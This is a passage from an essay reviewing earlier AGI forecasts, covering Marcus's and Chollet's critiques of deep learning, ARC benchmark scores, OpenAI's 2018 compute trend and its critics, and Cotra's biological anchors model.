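In the same week as Brooks's tables, Marcus, then at New York University, published *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*, which suggested that deep learning might be approaching a wall. Deep learning, he wrote, needed enormous amounts of data and could not easily transfer what it learned to a slightly different task. It had no natural way to handle nested structures, such as a clause within a clause, and was poor at inferring what a text left unstated. It did not combine well with existing knowledge, could not by itself tell causes from correlations, and relied on the world staying much the same. It was also opaque, hard to build into dependable products, and impossible to trust fully.

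Marcus wanted researchers to keep using deep learning, but he thought AGI would also need other methods, especially symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to variables, as in algebra. He gave no date for AGI.

One of his examples was the made-up word "schmister", defined as a sister between the ages of 10 and 21. Once you hear the definition, you know whether you have one, while the deep-learning systems of 2018 needed thousands or millions of examples to learn a concept. Two years later, OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 included almost the same test. The researchers defined an imaginary animal called a "whatpu", and the model used the word correctly in a sentence. The ability came from training a larger network on more text, without adding symbol manipulation.

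Marcus was still right that the method needed too much data, because GPT-3 was trained on hundreds of billions of word fragments before it learned "whatpu" from a definition. But scaling moved the need for data from each new task to a single enormous training run. That made the limitation much less important in practice, since a company pays for the training once and the model can then learn any number of new words.

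Transfer between tasks followed a similar course. In January 2020 Brooks challenged anyone to make a Go program play on an 18-by-18 board without retraining. KataGo, released the year before, could already do this because it had trained on boards of many sizes, which required no new theory of transfer. Language models also rely on varied training, on a vast scale. They are trained on most kinds of writing, so few tasks are completely unlike their training data.

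Reliability has improved more slowly. Brooks recalls asking ChatGPT for help with a compiler and getting detailed instructions for library functions that did not exist. He thinks constraining models with other software does more good than further training, and he credits specialized coding assistants with real progress. Mathematics supports his view that outside checks help. Lean, a conventional program built from explicit rules, will reject a false proof invented by a language model.

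This is also Marcus's best defense. In 2025 he argued that reasoning models that write and run code had vindicated his call for hybrid systems. He was partly right, because these models do use symbolic tools. But most of the tools already existed, such as Lean, which dates from 2013. The missing part was a neural network good enough to use them, and much of that came from scaling. Marcus was right that a hybrid would help, but his argument was no reason to expect that building one would take long.

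He has remained skeptical. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, that AI would not complete eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include turning written mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check, which AI now does, and writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize.

### Skill is not intelligence

Chollet, who was then at Google, gave the argument a more exact form in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He objected to judging a system by how well it performs a task, because designers can buy almost any level of skill with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills. In simplified form,

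intelligence ≈ average over tasks of [difficulty of generalizing / (built-in knowledge + experience)]

The paper measures these quantities in bits of information. To take a rough example based on experience alone, AlphaGo Zero practiced on about a hundred times as many games of Go as a top professional plays in a career. All else being equal, the professional would count as about a hundred times as intelligent at Go, despite losing every game to the program.

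Chollet accompanied the definition with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows about three pairs of small colored grids, in which a rule, such as filling every enclosed shape with yellow, turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only knowledge that young children have, such as what an object is and how to count. Chollet kept some of the puzzles private so that nobody could train on them.

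| Date | Version | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-3 | 0% |
| 2020 | ARC-AGI-1 | winner of an open contest | about 20% |
| 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o | 5% |
| December 2024 | ARC-AGI-1 | preview of OpenAI's o3 | 76%, or 88% with 172 times the computing |
| Spring 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | about 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54% |
| February 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 85% |
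| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | best public models | under 1% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-6 Astra | 63%, or 99.9% with an adapter |

The first four years support Chollet. Developers put far more computing into GPT-4o than into GPT-3, but it scored only five points higher. The 2020 contest winner did much better without deep learning, by searching through combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. In June 2024 Chollet said that OpenAI had set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years, because its success with language models had drawn everyone away from other ideas.

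Six months later o3 solved most of the puzzles. It was a language model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering, and OpenAI used much more computing power on each puzzle. Chollet called this a genuine breakthrough and argued that o3 differed in kind from earlier models. His claim that larger models alone would not solve ARC held up, but the method that did solve it was built on a language model. The earlier low scores had not meant that deep learning was a dead end.

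ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses puzzles in which several rules interact or a symbol's meaning depends on its context. Its results also include the cost of each answer, since a person can solve a puzzle for a few dollars. ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small games that come without instructions, and scores a system by how many actions it needs compared with people. It took five years for a system to do well on ARC-AGI-1 and less than one year on ARC-AGI-2. A model passed 60% on ARC-AGI-3 after six months.

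Some of this speed may come from training aimed at the tests. OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the puzzles in ARC's public training set, so its score should get less credit under Chollet's definition of intelligence. Testing on private puzzles rules out memorized answers but not familiarity with the format. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to prepare for in this way.

Chollet's current view differs greatly from Marcus's. He says AGI will have arrived when no one can invent tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. In 2025 he shortened his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five. He now runs a company that combines deep learning with automatic program writing, an approach he recommended in 2019.

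### From "it lacks X" to "AGI is far"

The general argument has four steps: AGI requires some ability X, current systems lack X, more data and computing will not supply it, and finding a method that does will take a long time. The skeptics of 2018 and 2019 had excellent evidence that the systems of the time lacked many abilities, but they offered much less evidence for the last two steps, which are needed to conclude that AGI is distant.

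| Missing ability | State in late 2026 | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Using a new word after one definition | routine | scaling |
| Following nested sentences and unstated implications | mostly solved | scaling |
| Solving unfamiliar grid puzzles | mostly solved | reinforcement learning and more computing per answer |
| Long chains of mathematical reasoning | research level | the same, with programs that check proofs |
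| Reliable answers where no program can check them | partial | better training and search tools |
| Lasting learning from new experience | missing, with stored notes as a substitute | |
| Learning language from as little as a child hears | missing | |
| Handling objects as deftly as a person | missing | |

Scaling supplied most of what skeptics thought language models would lack. For reasoning, developers needed a new method, or at least a new use for an old one, which arrived about four years after GPT-3. Neither took the decades that Brooks allows for a research idea, because the new method built on working systems.

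Brooks also argued in January 2025 that people can't trust what language models produce because they only pick likely next words, and he mocked the belief that such a system could program as well as a person. His description left out that companies were already rewarding models for correct answers instead of likely ones, and that even a system that only predicts the next line of a proof has to do some mathematics to predict it well. By November 2026, AI was completing software tasks that take people about a week.

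It also matters whether the missing abilities arrive separately or together. Suppose AGI lacks three abilities, and each has an even chance of arriving within five years. If they arrive independently, the chance of having all three within t years is

(1 − 2^(−t/5))³

which reaches one half after about 11 years. If a single advance supplies all three, the answer is five years. Marcus's list looked like ten separate problems, but larger language models eased several of them at once. This is why a long list of defects gives little indication of how far away AGI is, much as a count of missing insights gave none to Yudkowsky.

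### Robots

The argument has held up best for robots. Brooks reports that suction grippers have become much better at picking objects out of jumbled piles, while progress on hands with fingers has been very slow. He dismisses most humanoid robot demonstrations as theater, performed on hard, clean floors after practice for that exact setting. The companies planning to put humanoids in people's homes all relied on a remote operator to control the robot. In mid-2026 he still knew of no convincing demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van to a front door, which he had thought a laboratory might manage from 2025.

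Brooks believes companies are collecting the wrong data. A person carrying shopping feels its weight shift and braces it with an elbow or hip. He argues that training in simulation tends to ignore such forces or cancel them out, treating the robot like a video game character. He has spent decades building robots, and one of his companies delivered thousands of humanoid robots to factories, so this objection is more credible than his views on language models.

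It also explains why scaling worked so much sooner for language than for robotics. The internet already held trillions of words when researchers learned how to use them, but nobody had recorded what hands feel when they open a jar. Robot companies have to produce that data slowly, with real machines. Driverless cars fall in between, because Waymo could record millions of miles of ordinary driving and a car only has to steer, accelerate and brake without touching anything.

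How distant this makes AGI depends on the definition. The 2016 survey asked about machines that could do every task, including folding laundry and lifting patients. Legg's minimal AGI and the definition used by the Forecasting Research Institute leave out most physical work, so a system without hands could meet either. Brooks would answer that intelligence grows out of acting in the world, a view he has held since the 1980s. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is strong evidence that much of intelligence doesn't develop that way.

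In *Five new technology predictions for the next decade* (2025), Brooks predicts that the dexterity of robots in use will remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036. If a robot could fold a stranger's laundry as quickly as a shop employee before then, that would be good evidence against him.

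## OpenAI's 2018 extrapolation of training compute

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018), a blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. That was a 300,000-fold increase, whereas doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have given a sevenfold one. Some readers concluded that AGI might be close, and others that AI research would soon run out of money.

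### Fifteen models

Amodei and Hernandez based the trend on 15 models, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in late 2017. The others included image classifiers, speech recognizers, translation systems and programs that played Atari games and Dota 2. They picked well-known models that had used a lot of compute for their time and whose developers had published enough detail to estimate it.

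They estimated compute in two ways. For AlexNet they could count the arithmetic directly:

1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-adds × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-add as two operations, and the factor of 3 is included because learning from an image takes about three times as much arithmetic as classifying it. OpenAI also estimated the compute from the hardware. Two graphics cards running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed perform about 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, almost the same figure. OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that spans more than five orders of magnitude.

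A 3.4-month doubling time means growth of 2^(12/3.4), or about 11.5-fold, per year. AI Impacts quotes an early version of the post that says 3.5 months, the figure some critics used. Better chips explained only part of the growth. Most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. Until 2014 most runs used one to eight graphics chips, and over the next two years large runs used 10 to 100. A later addendum extended the data back to 1959 and showed that compute had doubled about every two years before 2012, with little sign of the booms and busts in AI funding.

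OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the number of chips and physics would limit their efficiency. But it thought the trend in training compute could last several more years, because the largest runs used hardware worth only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. OpenAI gave no date for AGI and warned that past trends could not show how long this one would last or what would happen while it continued. Greg Brockman went further, telling a House committee that OpenAI expected the trend to continue for five years with existing hardware technology. Elsewhere, he used the trend to argue that AGI in the near term was plausible.

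An appendix listed important results that had needed little compute. "Attention Is All You Need," which introduced the transformer, the most important invention for the next decade, used about a twenty-thousandth as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, too little to appear in the main chart.

### Where the line would have led

AlphaGo Zero took about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOP by the estimate current in 2018. Between its publication in October 2017 and the release of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, compute should have doubled 27.3 times:

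1.6 × 10²³ × 2^27.3 ≈ 2.6 × 10³¹ FLOP

Epoch AI lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 50,000. The record had grown 3,000-fold, or about 2.8-fold per year, doubling every eight months.

This is slower than the growth rates Epoch AI reports, because AlphaGo Zero used far more compute than was typical at the time, and GPT-3 used only twice as much two and a half years later. Epoch AI found in 2024 that the AlphaGo models alone made growth look faster before them and slower afterward. Without them, compute for the ten largest models grew 4.2-fold per year after 2018. The November 2026 edition of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports fivefold growth per year for leading language models since 2020. Extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4.2-fold per year gives almost exactly the compute used for Grok 4.

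The slowdown was visible by 2021. *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021) found that the compute used in the largest training run had doubled less than once since 2018, after doubling about ten times in the previous three years. The post estimated that a run on the trend line would have needed about 100 times GPT-3's compute and cost between $200 million and $1.5 billion.

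Even this was open to dispute, because a single model could change the answer. An earlier calculation had put AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft program, at 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly on the trend, by assuming that each of 600 versions of the program had trained for the full two weeks. The 2021 post instead assumed 12 agents training for 44 days and got 2 × 10²³. A reader then spotted a confusion about Google's chips and lowered that to 6 × 10²², one-fortieth of the earlier figure.

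AlphaGo Zero's figure is also uncertain. A later table from Epoch AI puts it at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about 250 times lower than OpenAI's estimate. If that is right, Google's translation system of September 2016, at 6.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, still held the record in 2017. Compute doubled every 3.5 months from AlexNet to that system, which supports OpenAI's measurement of the early years. But it doubled only every eight months from that system to GPT-3, which would mean that the fast trend had ended more than a year before OpenAI described it.

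Epoch AI tentatively suggests that deep-learning experiments before about 2018 were small compared with the available hardware, so researchers could scale up quickly by using more of it. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP, they needed large, specially built clusters, which take longer to finance and construct. On this account, growth was rapid because researchers were catching up with existing hardware, and nobody should have expected that pace to last.

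### The case that more compute would keep working

A trend in compute matters for AGI only if more compute produces better AI. The best evidence for this before 2020 came from Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu, in *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically* (2017). They trained networks for translation, word prediction, image classification and speech recognition on data sets of increasing size. In each case, over a wide range, the error followed a simple curve:

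error = a × D^(−β)

Here D is the amount of data, and a and β are constants for the task. For images and speech, β was about 0.3, so ten times as much data halved the error. For predicting words, β was about 0.07, so the same increase reduced the error by only 15%. Better network designs lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

This study's exponent made Irpan worry about labels. The study also allows a rough estimate of how much OpenAI's trend would reduce error. If the best model size for images grows as D^0.573, where D is the amount of data, and compute is proportional to model size times D, then tenfold more compute allows training on 4.3 times as much data and cuts the error by about a third. The improvement is dependable, but each further cut of a third requires another tenfold increase in compute.

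In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers had first tried to build human knowledge into their programs. This helped for a while and was satisfying to the researchers, but programs that relied on search or learning overtook theirs as computing became cheaper. Sutton thought researchers kept making this mistake because they planned as if the available computing power would stay the same.

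Brooks replied within a week that people were still part of the process, since they had designed the structure that lets successful vision networks recognize an object wherever it appears in a picture. He also pointed out that chips were no longer improving as fast as before. The first objection limits Sutton's lesson but doesn't refute it, because the transformer, also a human design, succeeded by making good use of more computing.

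Sutton gave no dates, and his argument supports much slower growth than OpenAI's chart showed. He relied on the falling price of computing. Estimates available in 2018 had that price dropping tenfold every four to 12 years, which increases compute 1.2- to 1.8-fold per year at constant spending. The rest of the 11.5-fold annual increase in OpenAI's chart had to come from bigger budgets.

### The case that money would run out

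Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for AI Impacts, worked out how long budgets could keep up. Compute for the largest run was growing tenfold every 0.97 years. If the price of computing falls tenfold every p years, the time for the cost of a run to grow tenfold is

1 / (1/0.97 − 1/p)

With p between four and 12, this gives 1.05 to 1.3 years. Carey's own figures are slightly longer, at 1.1 to 1.4 years, because of an algebra slip. He put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million, including the experiments before the final run. A company could perhaps spend $20 billion, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google, on one experiment, and the trend would reach that in 3.5 to 4.5 years. A government willing to spend 1% of US GDP, or $200 billion, could continue the trend for five to six years, and radically cheaper chips might add another three or four.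 Carey concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years and might well end sooner.

He did not conclude that AGI was far off. If the trend held until 2021, the largest run would use more computation than simulating a human brain for 18 years, using a middling estimate of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s for the brain. He also suggested asking whether AGI was as close to AlphaGo Zero as AlphaGo Zero was to AlexNet. Anyone who thought it was further away should expect AGI to take more than six years.

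Later that year, Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"*, another guest post for AI Impacts, that the data were if anything discouraging. People already knew how much AI had improved, so learning that this had taken 300,000 times as much compute, rather than ten times, meant that each unit of compute had achieved less than they thought. It also meant that progress depended on growth that could not last. Garfinkel noted that people usually draw this conclusion in other fields. For example, nobody takes rising drug research budgets as a sign of coming breakthroughs when companies aren't finding more drugs.

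Over the next few years, a blunter version of these arguments circulated among people who followed AI forecasts. In this version, if OpenAI's trend continued, a single training run would cost about $1 trillion by 2025. No one would pay that much, so unless AGI came first, growth in compute would stop and another AI winter would follow. With Carey's inputs, the cost of a run would reach $1 trillion earlier, in 2023 or 2024.

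### Slower growth that people could afford

Neither the trillion-dollar training run nor the AI winter happened. The table uses data mainly from Epoch to show the compute and estimated cost of some milestone models.

| Model | Date | Training compute (FLOP) | Estimated cost of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | September 2012 | 4.7 × 10¹⁷ | less than a week on two graphics cards |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 1.6 × 10²³ or 6.5 × 10²⁰ | $3–10 million |
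| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10²³ | $5–12 million |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | tens of millions of dollars |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ or 6.4 × 10²⁵ | about $200 million |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | $490 million |

Developers now rarely reveal how much training compute they use, so Epoch AI had to infer several figures from test scores, a method typically off by a factor of about two. Informal outside estimates put the training compute of the largest 2026 models a little above 10²⁷ FLOP. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* used Epoch's data through July 2026 and found that the most expensive known run still cost hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4.

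Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* estimated in 2025 that the cost of the largest runs was growing 2.4-fold per year, and the 2026 trends page gives 3.5-fold. Carey's calculation implied annual growth of six- to ninefold. At the newer rates, starting from Grok 4, the cost of a run would reach his $20 billion corporate limit between mid-2028 and late 2029, and $1 trillion between 2031 and 2034. His limit was too low because he tied it to research budgets that have since grown enormously.

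The skeptics were right that the 3.4-month doubling trend couldn't last, and it ended even before the money ran out. But those who took Carey's ceiling as a forecast of AI's abilities were wrong to assume that AI needed such growth to keep improving. Carey himself had predicted only the end of the trend. GPT-3, GPT-4 and the reasoning models all came after the trend had broken, at a pace that would have surprised anyone expecting a stall.

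Garfinkel's reasoning also works in reverse. If compute grew more slowly than people believed, each unit of it achieved more, and the growth could continue for longer. Developers also learned to use compute more efficiently. In 2022 DeepMind trained Chinchilla with slightly less compute than its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla was a quarter of the size and was trained on more than four times as much text, and it did better on nearly every test. Optimists who relied on OpenAI's rate were right that capability would keep rising but badly wrong about how much compute that would take.

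### What the largest run no longer measures

OpenAI measured the compute used to train a single model because it seemed most likely to track how powerful the best models were. That was reasonable when training consisted almost entirely of one long phase of learning from data. Language models now go through pre-training on text and then post-training, in which developers reward good answers.

For years, pre-training used about 100 times as much compute as post-training. In September 2024, the first reasoning models showed how to use much more post-training effectively. Epoch AI estimates that tripling post-training became at least as useful as tripling pre-training, and that the new methods could match earlier performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. GPT-4.5 cost about $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train, so tripling pre-training would have added $400 million,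 while tripling post-training would have added only $4 million. This is why OpenAI could release GPT-5 with less training compute than GPT-4.5.

This change was the most important advance of 2024, and a forecaster who tracked only the size of the largest training run would have missed it. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48%, while o1, a closely related model with reasoning training and more time per question, scored 77%. On the hardest problems in a standard set of competition mathematics, the score rose from 50% to 95%. Epoch AI says using the same small amount of extra compute for pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

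But post-training is cheap to scale only while it makes up a small share of the total cost. Tripling a $2 million post-training budget four times brings it to $162 million, nearly as much as the pre-training. Epoch therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

Training compute also no longer determines a single level of performance, because models such as o3 score higher when they use more compute to answer a question. Developers also use a great deal of compute on experiments before a large training run. According to Epoch AI, final training runs accounted for only about 10% of OpenAI's spending on research computing in 2024.

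Those experiments may explain why the biggest model isn't always the best. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from the newsletter Transformer, reports that Grok 4 was not judged markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked improvements its rivals had found by experiment.

### Forecasting inputs and forecasting abilities

Compute trends are most useful for predicting compute. Epoch AI tested this use by projecting forward from GPT-3 as if later models were unknown. Growth of four- to fivefold per year gives 1–3 × 10²⁵ FLOP by March 2023, and Epoch's estimate for GPT-4 is 2.1 × 10²⁵. The test slightly overstates the method's accuracy because the growth rate came partly from later models. A forecaster with only pre-GPT-3 data could have chosen any rate between three- and sevenfold per year. The resulting range of forecasts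 would still have included Epoch's estimate for GPT-4, whereas OpenAI's 11.5-fold rate gives about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than ten times that estimate.

Developers can also predict a model's error on test text. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had accurately forecast the finished model's error from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted the success rate on a set of simple programming problems. But some abilities were unpredictable. For example, larger models had been doing worse on a test of judging gambles by their odds rather than their outcomes, but GPT-4 got nearly everything right.

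A smooth fall in error can produce a sudden change in ability. Suppose a task has 50 steps, and one mistake ruins the result. If the model gets each step right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p⁵⁰:

0.90⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 60%

Forecasters could predict when the model would become useful if they knew exactly how p would improve. But they know only the average error in predicting the next word, and nobody knows how that translates into p for writing software or running a laboratory. Many tasks also let a model check its work and recover from mistakes, which changes the calculation.

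Holding the record for training compute is also weak evidence that a system is general. By the 2018 estimates, AlphaGo Zero used 84 times as much compute as GPT-2, mostly for self-play. Yet GPT-2 was much closer to the systems people now argue about calling AGI, so a forecaster in 2018 who followed the largest training run would have focused on the wrong kind of model.

No one knows yet how much compute AGI requires. By 2025, training Grok 4 had taken about as much compute as Carey estimated for simulating an 18-year childhood, and Grok 4 wasn't AGI. But Carey's comparison applied only to an algorithm that learns as efficiently as a person does, and no one has developed such an algorithm.

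Even a forecaster who knew how much compute AGI required would have got the date wrong by using OpenAI's growth rate. If AGI took 10³⁰ FLOP, a forecaster in 2017 using that rate would have predicted it for early 2024. At the 2.8-fold yearly growth from AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, training compute would reach 10³⁰ FLOP in 2032, without accounting for algorithmic progress.

### When money, chips or power would bind

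The first limit on growth may be the length of training runs. Developers have lengthened their runs by about 1.4-fold per year since 2020, which accounts for roughly a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI argues that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense, because a developer would do better to wait for newer chips and methods. It expects the largest runs to reach this limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029. If runs then stopped getting longer and nothing else made up the difference, compute growth of fivefold per year would fall to about 3.6-fold.

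The supply of chips could slow growth soon afterward. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold per year. A few leading companies have grown faster than that by taking a larger share of the total. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI computing in 2025. If their share doubled every year, they would be using all of it in about two years. After that, their training compute could grow faster than the world's supply only if they moved computing from serving customers to training.

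Faster chip production would be hard to pay for. Companies already spend close to $1 trillion a year on AI infrastructure, and Epoch AI thinks speeding up the expansion further would require dramatic economic changes. If that is right, cost will limit the industry's total supply of chips well before it limits the size of any single training run.

Electricity looks like a less urgent constraint. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours, and the power needed for the largest runs doubles every year. A one-gigawatt data center running for nine months would use about 21 times as much electricity as training Grok 4 did, and companies can build one in about two years. The 2026 trends page projects that compute and power will keep growing through 2030.

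The data centers under construction give some idea of how far training runs could grow before then. Grok 4's training took the equivalent of 246 million hours on one Nvidia H100 chip. Meta's Hyperion data center should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If Meta used the whole site for one nine-month run, at the efficiency of Grok 4's training, the run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 300,000 times the 2018 estimate for AlphaGo Zero, an increase as large as the one from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero. On OpenAI's trend, training runs would have reached that size by the end of 2022.

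## Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors

Predicting when AGI will arrive from the growth of training runs requires an estimate of how large they must become. Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) based that estimate on biology and combined it with forecasts of research progress, chip prices and budgets. Cotra defined transformative AI (TAI) as AI that would raise economic growth from roughly 3% a year to 30%. She wrote the report at Open Philanthropy and released it as a draft, warning in *Draft report on AI timelines* that the numbers were "very much in flux". Her model gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

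### The calculation

In Cotra's model, transformative AI becomes affordable in the first year when

FLOP per dollar × largest budget ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods / gain from better methods since 2020

Cotra expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2025, and that amount to double every two and a half years. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion in 2025, with the cost doubling about every two years until it reached 1% of US GDP. Better methods would halve the compute needed for training every two to three and a half years. She capped their total gain by 2100 at between 100-fold and 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor.

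In a rough calculation for 2045, a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOP and 1% of GDP is about $440 billion, so the largest affordable run is about 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. Cotra's middle anchor requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods. If better methods have cut that by a factor of 1,000, the maximum in her model, the requirement is 3 × 10³¹ FLOP, which is just affordable. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single numbers. Her more demanding anchors, and a 10% chance that none of the anchors would be enough, moved the median to 2052.

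### Six anchors

| Anchor | Source of the estimate | Median FLOP with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | a brain's computation from birth to age 32, times 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | brain-sized model, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback over 1 to 32 years | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | brain-sized model, feedback over 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
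| Long-horizon neural network | brain-sized model, feedback over 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | all the computation in our ancestors' nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these is enough | | | 10% |

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for the brain by a billion seconds to get 10²⁴ FLOP. She then raised this a thousandfold, partly because AI systems need so much more data than people do. She also ruled out anything below 10²³ FLOP, the size of the AlphaStar run, and discounted values up to 10²⁷, reasoning that if a cheap run could produce transformative AI, some company would already have done it. This adjustment raised the lifetime median from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ and was one reason she gave the anchor so little weight.

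The three neural-network anchors, which together have 65% of the weight, assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP per second of its own experience, ten times her figure for the brain. By the proportions of existing networks, such a model would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain. Its training would require

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

Here F is the FLOP per second of experience, P the number of parameters, and K × P^α the number of data points needed, with K about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the "effective horizon", the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. For predicting the next word, that is about a second. For running a company it might be years. With the medium-horizon median of 8.8 hours, or 32,000 seconds, the formula gives

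10¹⁶ × 32,000 × 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 2 × 10³⁵

This is several times her published median, which came from combining whole distributions.

Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty. She thought models trained with short horizons could automate much of customer service, routine programming and research assistance. But she expected transformative AI to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution had selected for that ability over generations lasting months or years, which suggested a longer horizon. H could still be shorter if developers rewarded each step instead of waiting for the outcome, if they built long chains of reasoning from short ones, or if skills learned on short tasks carried over to longer ones.

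The genome anchor assumes that a few hundred million parameters could describe a learner, as 750 megabytes of DNA do. Cotra doubted that researchers would soon find such a compact design. As a test, she considered a program that learns an unfamiliar video game in about an hour, as a person can. If such a design were enough, training the program would cost only two or three million dollars, yet nobody had done it. With an ordinary network, training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or $200 million. GPT-4 used roughly that much compute in 2023, but the first high score on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 came only in September 2026, from a model that had probably used at least fifty times as much. The comparison is loose because neither model was built mainly for this skill.

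For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, doing 10⁴ FLOP/s, and that 10²¹ such animals were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP. People often treat this as an upper limit on the computation AGI could need. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* objects that the estimate counts the animals' computation but omits the computation needed to simulate their environment. That extra computation is trivial for text or an Atari game, but it might not be for hundreds of millions of years of natural selection.

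### The compute forecast

Cotra's figures for 2025 imply a largest training run of

4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar × $1 billion = 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. It cost only half as much as Cotra expected, but each dollar bought more than twice as much computing, so the two errors roughly cancelled out. Even separately, they are small for a five-year forecast made when the largest training runs cost a few million dollars.

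The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament predicted training budgets much less accurately than Cotra, although they had two more years of evidence. Their median forecast for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and they expected budgets to grow and chips to improve more slowly than she did. When Hadshar put their answers into Cotra's model, the chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2050 fell from 46% to 20%. The superforecasters were closer to the truth than Cotra on the efficiency of methods, expecting the compute requirement to halve every 1.6 years.

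Cotra's compute forecast will probably become less accurate. The rates at which she expects budgets and prices to change after 2025 imply that compute will grow about 1.9-fold a year, while Epoch AI reports fivefold annual growth for leading language models.

### Where the forecast went wrong

In 2023 Tom Davidson, also at Open Philanthropy, published a successor model in which AI speeds up AI research. It moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043. In 2025 John Crox graded Davidson's inputs against data from Epoch AI. Scott Alexander used the results in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), which partly defends Cotra's report.

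| Growth per year | Forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of methods | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The forecast column simplifies Cotra's model, in which growth rates changed over time, and the column's first entry is derived from the other two. Even so, the main error is clearly in algorithmic progress, which accounts for about three quarters of the gap in effective compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

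Cotra admitted that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other part of the model. She relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI, who took six image classifiers dating from 2012 to 2019 and retrained each until it matched AlexNet's performance. The newest needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had, which meant the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because she thought researchers couldn't aim at it as directly as at a fixed image test, and because it might require separate advances in vision, language and movement.

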